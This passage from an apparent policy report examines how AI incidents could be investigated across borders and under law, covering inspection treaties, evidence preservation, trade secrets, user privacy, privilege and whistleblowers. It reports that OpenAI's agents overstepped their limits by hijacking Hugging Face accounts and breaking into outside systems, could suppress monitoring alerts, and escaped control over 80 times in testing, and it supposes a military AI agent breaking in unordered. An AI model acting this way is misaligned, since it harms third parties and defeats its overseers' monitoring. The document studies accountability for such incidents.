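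China withheld much of the raw data. The experts asked for anonymised records of 174 early patients but received mostly summaries and analyses. The joint report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The team's leader, Peter Ben Embarek, later said that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to discuss the possibility only if the report did not recommend specific studies of it. WHO's director-general said the assessment had not been extensive enough, and in July 2021 China rejected a second phase that would have included laboratory audits.

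The Ghouta inspectors had far less time than the experts in Wuhan, but they could collect their own samples and test them abroad. An AI investigation would usually be more like the Wuhan study, because the host holds the data and can choose what to hand over. Before agreeing to travel, the team should insist on the right to run its own searches.

### Proposals to inspect AI across borders

Most published proposals for international AI inspection deal with limits on training, not with accidents. Inspectors would try to find out how many AI chips a country has and whether anyone is using them for a prohibited purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which members would accept continuous on-site checks at declared chip clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds cameras, satellite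 images and visits to suspected hidden clusters. It also borrows a practice from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors check a building during construction to make sure it has no secret rooms.

Such inspections could start fairly soon. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace monitoring technology that is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though it requires many people and does not provide continuous monitoring. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that, to protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks when checking whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment.

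These methods would help an accident investigator only a little, because counting chips does not show why an agent attacked another company. But inspection staff would already have visas, secure equipment and contacts at the site, all of which take time to arrange after an incident.

*Physical AI* (2026) comes closer to what an accident investigator needs. It calls for common incident categories, compatible event records, reliable ways to identify a model, and shared investigation procedures, without asking countries to adopt identical laws. With these in place, a joint inquiry wouldn't have to spend its first weeks working out whether two countries' logs describe the same agent.

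Governments have so far agreed to discuss AI incidents but not to admit inspectors. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. When the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, outlined the plans on 10 November, he did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

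It is also unclear who in China would handle a technical question. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that many Chinese ministries and agencies have an interest in AI but Beijing has no clearly empowered body for evaluating frontier risks. Diplomats can pass on a warning, but they could not judge whether a set of transcripts was complete.

A separate statement, led by Finland and Norway, asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers something like the IAEA, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Twenty-two leaders signed the statement at its launch, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that those of the United States, China,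 Britain and France did not, and that the text is not binding. An inspectorate without the United States and China could train investigators and help victims, but it would have no right to enter the places where most of the evidence is.

### When a government keeps inspectors out

A developer willing to admit foreign investigators may be prevented by its own country's laws. China's Data Security Law restricts what companies can give foreign authorities. The US government could use export controls in a similar way, since showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export under American rules. Trump said in September that the United States was well ahead of China in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up".

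That attitude fits an argument in War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*. States might accept mutual monitoring if each fears being surprised by the other, but a country that expects a lasting lead gains little from monitoring and may give away secrets. According to the article, in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

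Governments might accept an incident inquiry more readily than permanent monitoring because it requires less access. They could approve named members of a standing team in advance, much as they accept a list of nuclear inspectors, and agree that the team would see only records connected to an incident. American law already has a procedure for bringing IAEA inspectors into private sites. *22 USC 8122* (OpenJurist) requires the inspectors and government representatives to present their credentials to the owner, and it preserves the government's right to limit access.

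#### Models run by armed forces and intelligence services

Existing rules mostly leave military systems out. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Annex 13 does not cover military aircraft. The framework that Gomez and colleagues tested follows such exclusions, so it discarded an incident involving military targeting. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an important exception, but states accepted it for weapons they had promised to give up entirely, and they have made no such promise about military AI.

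On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. Without access to the other's systems, each government has to rely on the other's assurance that it is complying.

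In practice, only officials of the state that controls a classified system, with the right clearances, are likely to investigate a failure inside it. The developer that supplied the model may not be able to help, because the logs may be on a military network it cannot access. A national investigation board could cover such cases if its statute let it keep a small team with security clearances and publish a summary.

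Rival governments might both want an inquiry if one country's military AI agent broke into the other's systems without orders. The victim could mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate, so the agent's owner would have a strong reason to show that nobody had ordered it. But a state that had ordered the break-in might fake transcripts for the same reason. The victim's experts would therefore want to rerun the agent from its original instructions to see whether it broke in again, but few armed forces would allow this.

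Rival states have shared sensitive military data before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that under START I, a nuclear arms treaty signed in 1991, Washington and Moscow exchanged almost all the measurements that their missiles transmitted during test flights. They also had to provide any equipment and formatting information needed to interpret the recordings. The NTSB had no such guarantee when it needed data from Tesla's cars that only Tesla could decode. But each superpower gave up its own secrets in exchange for the other's, and a state that believes its AI is far ahead may not consider such an exchange fair.

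### A developer in one country and victims in others

OpenAI is an American company, but its agents' victims included a German wiki and a portal used by an Australian government agency. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that a researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, found evidence that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and used them to probe the site. OpenAI acknowledged some of its agents' other activity only after outsiders reported it.

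Several authorities could claim jurisdiction over this case. *L'Alabama ouvre une enquête sur le piratage d'Hugging Face* describes a subpoena from Alabama for OpenAI's internal documents on security and staff supervision, and the European Commission was also questioning the company. Both were considering whether OpenAI had broken laws in their own jurisdictions, but no country was responsible for finding the causes on everyone's behalf.

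In aviation, the state where the aircraft came down leads the investigation, partly because the wreckage is there. It is unclear which state that would be here, because the "crash" happened on American computers and on servers in other countries at the same time. In an AI incident, the developer holds most of the evidence, so the developer's home state should normally lead, which in this case would be the United States. Germany and Australia would each appoint an accredited representative with the right to see the transcripts, propose questions and searches, and publish a dissent.

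This arrangement has two serious problems. The United States has no AI investigation board, and its government has a strong interest in the success of American developers. The agreement could therefore give the home state 14 days to open an independent inquiry. If it did not, the victims' states could open a joint inquiry, and the home state would have to preserve the evidence and pass their requests to the developer. Those states might still get little from it, but they could combine the evidence they already held, and the public would know that the home state had declined to open an inquiry.

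Some governments would not learn of an incident that harmed their own people. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. None of the twenty had a body responsible for spotting the same failure across several models or companies. For a joint inquiry, someone would have to notify every affected state, and usually only the developer can identify those states.

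### Evidence that can be copied or deleted

Arms control offers good rules for getting inspectors into a site, but its timetables depend on evidence being hard to destroy. Sarin leaves chemical traces in soil, and the Ghouta inspectors found them after a delay of five days. The challenge inspection rules allow the same delay, since the host gets 12 hours' notice and then has up to 108 hours to let inspectors inside. An AI developer could make encrypted logs unreadable in seconds by deleting the key.

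Watching the exits would not help much either. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can monitor vehicles leaving the site, but they cannot search departing staff, who could be carrying a drive. The data could also be sent over a network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second could send abroad in about 27 minutes.

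Managed access also has to work differently in an AI inquiry than in a chemical inspection. A chemical inspector can learn something from the shape of covered equipment, and it rarely matters if the host logs off the computers. In an AI inquiry, the computers hold the evidence, often in the same files as the secrets. *Proving the Negative* notes that one chip cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, and that even summary data could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power. It calls for monitoring that separates proof of compliance from all other information, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

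Inspectors also lack a test as dependable as a chemical one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Someone investigating a known incident has an easier job and can rerun the model, but only if the host supplies the right version.

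However, data can survive in copies that the host does not control. In 2021 the American biologist Jesse Bloom found that a US government archive had removed genetic sequences of early coronavirus samples from Wuhan at the request of the Chinese researchers who had submitted them. He recovered the files from Google's cloud storage and partly reconstructed 13 early viruses. Investigators similarly used Hugging Face's records to check OpenAI's account. A treaty on AI incidents could require automatic deposits of log hashes in a neutral country throughout the year. The hashes would expose later tampering, but not entries falsified before the deposit.

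Investigators could then accept a wait for entry, as chemical inspectors do, as long as states had to preserve records from the moment they received notice. The table compares the terms of entry that apply to states and to private developers.

| | State | Private developer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the right of entry | Treaty, or consent to a single mission | Agreement, or national law |
| Notice | Chemical: 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 before entry. Nuclear: usually 24 hours or 2. Without a treaty: days to months of talks | Whatever the agreement says, or none if inspectors have a warrant |
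| Power to refuse | None under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but nobody can force the state to comply | Can decline an agreement, or contest a legal demand in court |
| Penalty for refusal | Censure by other members, referral to the Security Council, possible sanctions | Bad publicity under an agreement, fines or court orders under a law |
| Protection of secrets | Managed access, with a duty to answer the inspectors' question some other way | Redactions, work on the developer's own machines, limits set by a court |
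| Who publishes | The international body, sometimes only to member states, or the lead state in aviation | The investigators, subject to agreed redactions, or the authority |

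## Protecting secrets, users and witnesses

Managed access lets a state shield secrets unrelated to the inspectors' question. A private developer has such secrets too, and its records may also contain customers' conversations and statements from employees who fear losing their jobs. The law protects all of these to some degree, but it can often do so by limiting what investigators do with evidence instead of stopping them from seeing it.

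### Trade secrets

In the United States, a trade secret can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses one. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned test data that Monsanto had sent to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. Monsanto objected to the agency publishing the data or using them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court's decision depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data. It did from 1972 to 1978, so the government would owe compensation for breaking that guarantee. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after 1978, because it knew by then that the agency could disclose safety data.

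A law on AI investigations should state from the start what investigators may publish. American AI developers could still argue that publication takes their property, because they need no permission to sell their products, whereas Monsanto got permission to sell pesticides in return for its data. But an investigator takes much less from a developer by reading a secret and keeping it confidential than by publishing it.

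Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold confidential commercial information. Under 49 U.S.C. 1114, however, the NTSB can publish trade secrets to protect health and safety, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to comment. METR had no comparable right to publish the non-public information that OpenAI redacted from its report.

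Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only strictly necessary data. They must also delete the data once they no longer need them. Deletion reduces the risk of theft, but a later inquiry could have nothing to re-examine unless someone else keeps the original.

### Users' conversations

Users' conversations matter most to investigators when an incident involves a product, such as a chatbot that encourages delusions. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing their contents. It allows exceptions, including for emergencies that could kill or seriously injure someone. Courts have not settled how the act applies to chatbot conversations, in which one party is the company's own software.

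EU data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and limits sharing to what is necessary for the purpose. It also restricts transfers to foreign courts and authorities, so an American board could have trouble obtaining European users' chats.

Investigators can reduce the intrusion through *de-identification*, using software to remove names, addresses and similar details. This is imperfect because what people write about can still identify them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. OpenAI (2025) cited legal scholarship on such failures when it tried to keep its users' conversations from the New York Times.

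### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. OpenAI argues that this was fair use, an exception to copyright. Although the case is not about safety, the judges have had to decide how outsiders can examine a developer's training data and logs.

The newspapers' lawyers searched the training data on machines that OpenAI supplied. They worked under a *protective order*, which limits who can see evidence and what they can do with it. In November 2024, after the lawyers had spent over 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased some of the results, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI disputes that it destroyed data. It says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that a change the Times had requested wiped the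 folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the lawyers only had to repeat their searches. On either account, the lawyers lost work because the defendant ran the machines. An incident team should keep its results on a drive that the developer cannot alter, even if the drive stays on the developer's premises.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. That duty ended on 26 September, although OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts. An order after an AI incident could be much narrower, because investigators would usually know the model version and the dates.

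#### The 20 million conversations

*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) describes how the newspapers asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. Conversations that reproduced no articles were still relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found that the smaller sample, de-identification and the protective order protected them adequately.

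In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI compared the order to letting someone who sues Google read the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The comparison is partly fair, since most people in the sample have no connection to the dispute. But if OpenAI had selected the conversations, the newspapers could not have calculated how often anything happened. METR had a similar problem with the first transcripts OpenAI chose for it.

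A sample this large can measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in it, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million conversations, though allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 0.8 and 1.8. But sampling is a poor way to find a particular conversation. If OpenAI held 20 billion logs, a given log would have a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample. Investigators looking for the chat that preceded a death would need to search by account and date instead.

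In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. Incident investigators could similarly compare logs from before and after a developer's repair to check whether it worked.

The newspapers have since asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denies breaking a preservation order or misrepresenting its search tools. If the missing logs differed from the rest, the sample would be biased, however large.

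The court appears not to have ruled on that request by early December. It had also not decided whether the training was fair use when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) described the case on 2 November, and the litigation was still active later that month.

Court supervision gave the newspapers access that OpenAI had fought, but the process was slow. According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded conversations in May 2025, about eight months before Stein's ruling. A standing team could save some of that time by writing the terms of a protective order into its confidentiality agreement with each developer.

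### Keeping safety reports out of damages suits

Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), nobody can use an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* (Clark, 2025) explains that courts apply this ban to the board's own conclusions, such as the probable cause, but not to individual investigators' factual reports. A victim's lawyer can therefore use the facts and argue for a different cause. NTSB staff can testify only about facts, and nobody can compel them to appear at a trial.

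The ban gives manufacturers less reason to fight over every sentence of a report, and it keeps investigators out of court. It does not give witnesses immunity. An engineer who admits a mistake to the NTSB may still have to answer the same questions under oath in a lawsuit, and the ban does not cover criminal trials.

Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. The NTSB cannot release the audio and publishes only the relevant parts of the transcript. A litigant who wants more must convince a judge, who reviews the material privately, that a fair trial requires it. The same procedure would suit users' conversations after an AI incident.

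### Immunity for reporting near misses

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA set up a national reporting system the next year, but many pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes the names before sharing what it learns. Except for accidents and crimes, the FAA generally waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it within 10 days, had not acted deliberately and had no other violation in the previous five years.

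Denmark's experience suggests that people report more incidents when they are promised confidentiality and immunity. In 2001 it gave air traffic controllers both for prompt reports, and reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Some of the increase could have come from more such events, but such a large rise right after the law changed was probably due mostly to more reporting.

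Under a 10-day deadline, OpenAI's report on the alert of 27 June would have been due by 7 July, four days before agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems. But staff had dismissed the alert as part of a hacking test, and immunity cannot make people report a near miss they do not recognise.

Aviation's bargain would also need changes for AI. Pilots fear losing their licences, but AI engineers have no licences and regulators usually fine the company, so an engineer is more likely to fear the employer. AI companies would have to promise not to discipline staff for honest reports, and regulators could reduce a company's penalty for a promptly reported near miss unless it was deliberate or repeated. The reports should go to a body that cannot impose fines.

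### Legal privilege and internal reviews

Companies often ask lawyers to direct the review of a serious incident. *Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the *work-product* rule protects material prepared for expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. An investigator could demand OpenAI's log of the June alert, but perhaps not a lawyer's notes of what the on-call engineer remembered about it.

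Courts consider why a company commissioned a report when deciding whether the company can keep it private. After hackers stole customers' data from the retailer Target in 2013, the company ran an ordinary review and a separate one for its lawyers, and a court let it withhold most of the material from the second. The bank Capital One lost a similar argument in 2020 because it would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit. OpenAI has a better chance of keeping CrowdStrike's work private because CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's lawyers.

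Legal privilege can make a company's own review of an incident worse. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found from interviews that lawyers sometimes tell security firms not to write reports or make recommendations for repairs, in case a court later orders the company to disclose them.

Challenging a claim of privilege may lead to a long dispute. In the copyright litigation, Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had lost privilege over its lawyers' messages about deleting data from a pirate library. A judge decided in February 2026 that the messages could stay private, according to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*. Companies can also claim privilege too broadly. Clough (2026), in *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL Judge Told*, reports that people suing Meta over social media addiction allege it wrongly withheld tens of thousands of documents as privileged and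 produced them only after a court-ordered review.

A statute could require developers to give the safety team a factual timeline of the incident, kept separate from legal advice. It could also let them share privileged analysis with the team without losing privilege against everyone else. American banks already have this protection when they share privileged documents with their supervisors.

### Whistleblowers

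Employees can tell investigators about evidence that a company has not offered. In October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress.

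California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the employee who made the report monthly updates, and send directors and officers quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

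The danger threshold is high, since catastrophic risk means the same here as in the law's reporting rules. An engineer worried about an event like the July break-in might do better to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this general law protects employees in any industry who report a suspected legal violation to the government.

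The FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protection, although an earlier draft from the same sponsors did. The bill would let members of the public, including employees, send confidential incident reports to the Commerce Department, but it would not stop employers from firing employees who did so. General state laws would still apply, so protection would vary from state to state.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why witnesses might hesitate to cooperate with investigators. Around the beginning of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that all three had repeatedly broken rules on sensitive information,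 while the researchers called the stated reasons a pretext. Constantin writes that OpenAI had reportedly found that disappearing messages were switched on in the researchers' chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. But Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That fear would hinder the next inquiry even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings. SB 53 does not include research nonprofits such as METR among those to whom staff can make protected disclosures. A law or agreement should therefore name the investigators as people staff can speak to, and provide a secure channel that keeps records. The records would protect honest witnesses and help settle any later claim that someone had leaked unrelated secrets.

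### Candour and accountability

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the allegation is true, the state got far less by subpoena than METR got by invitation.

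The lawsuit gives developers a reason to be less open. The Associated Press reports that the attorney general cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Another company with a similar finding might decide not to publish it.

But the lawsuit is also good evidence for keeping enforcement. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is also examining the company's safeguards and conduct, both of which OpenAI kept out of METR's inquiry. If protection for safety investigations blocked cases like this one, a careless developer could avoid responsibility by admitting its failures to safety investigators.

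Investigations can also disadvantage victims. Clark notes that people suing after a plane crash may wait two years or more for wreckage and flight recorders, and that courts have let the NTSB exclude families' lawyers even from examinations that could damage evidence. AI investigations have less reason for such delays, because investigators can copy a log exactly and give the copy to a court while they keep working.

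#### Separate safety and enforcement inquiries

The US Air Force handles this conflict by running two inquiries after a serious crash. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality. A second board receives the factual evidence, takes its own testimony and writes a report for the public. A pilot injured while ejecting sued the makers of his equipment, who sought the confidential statements from the safety inquiry. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold them.

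An AI law could divide the evidence in a similar way.

| Evidence | Safety team | Enforcement authority | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, transcripts and deployment data | Full access | Its own copy, through a legal demand | Relevant parts, through a court |
| Experiments on the model | Designs them | Receives the results | Receive the results, subject to secrecy rules |
| Staff interviews | Confidential | Has to conduct its own | Can question staff under oath in a lawsuit |
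| Conclusions about the cause | Publishes them | Has to prove its own case | Can read them but not use them as evidence |

This arrangement would protect what people tell the safety team without making the developer's records secret. The protection should not cover lying to investigators or destroying evidence, and the team should be able to warn the authorities about an immediate danger.

The order of the two inquiries also matters. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987. In 1990 an appeals court set aside his convictions because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Prosecutors in an AI case should therefore secure their own copy of the evidence before a safety team compels anyone to testify under immunity, and the team should keep those interviews private.
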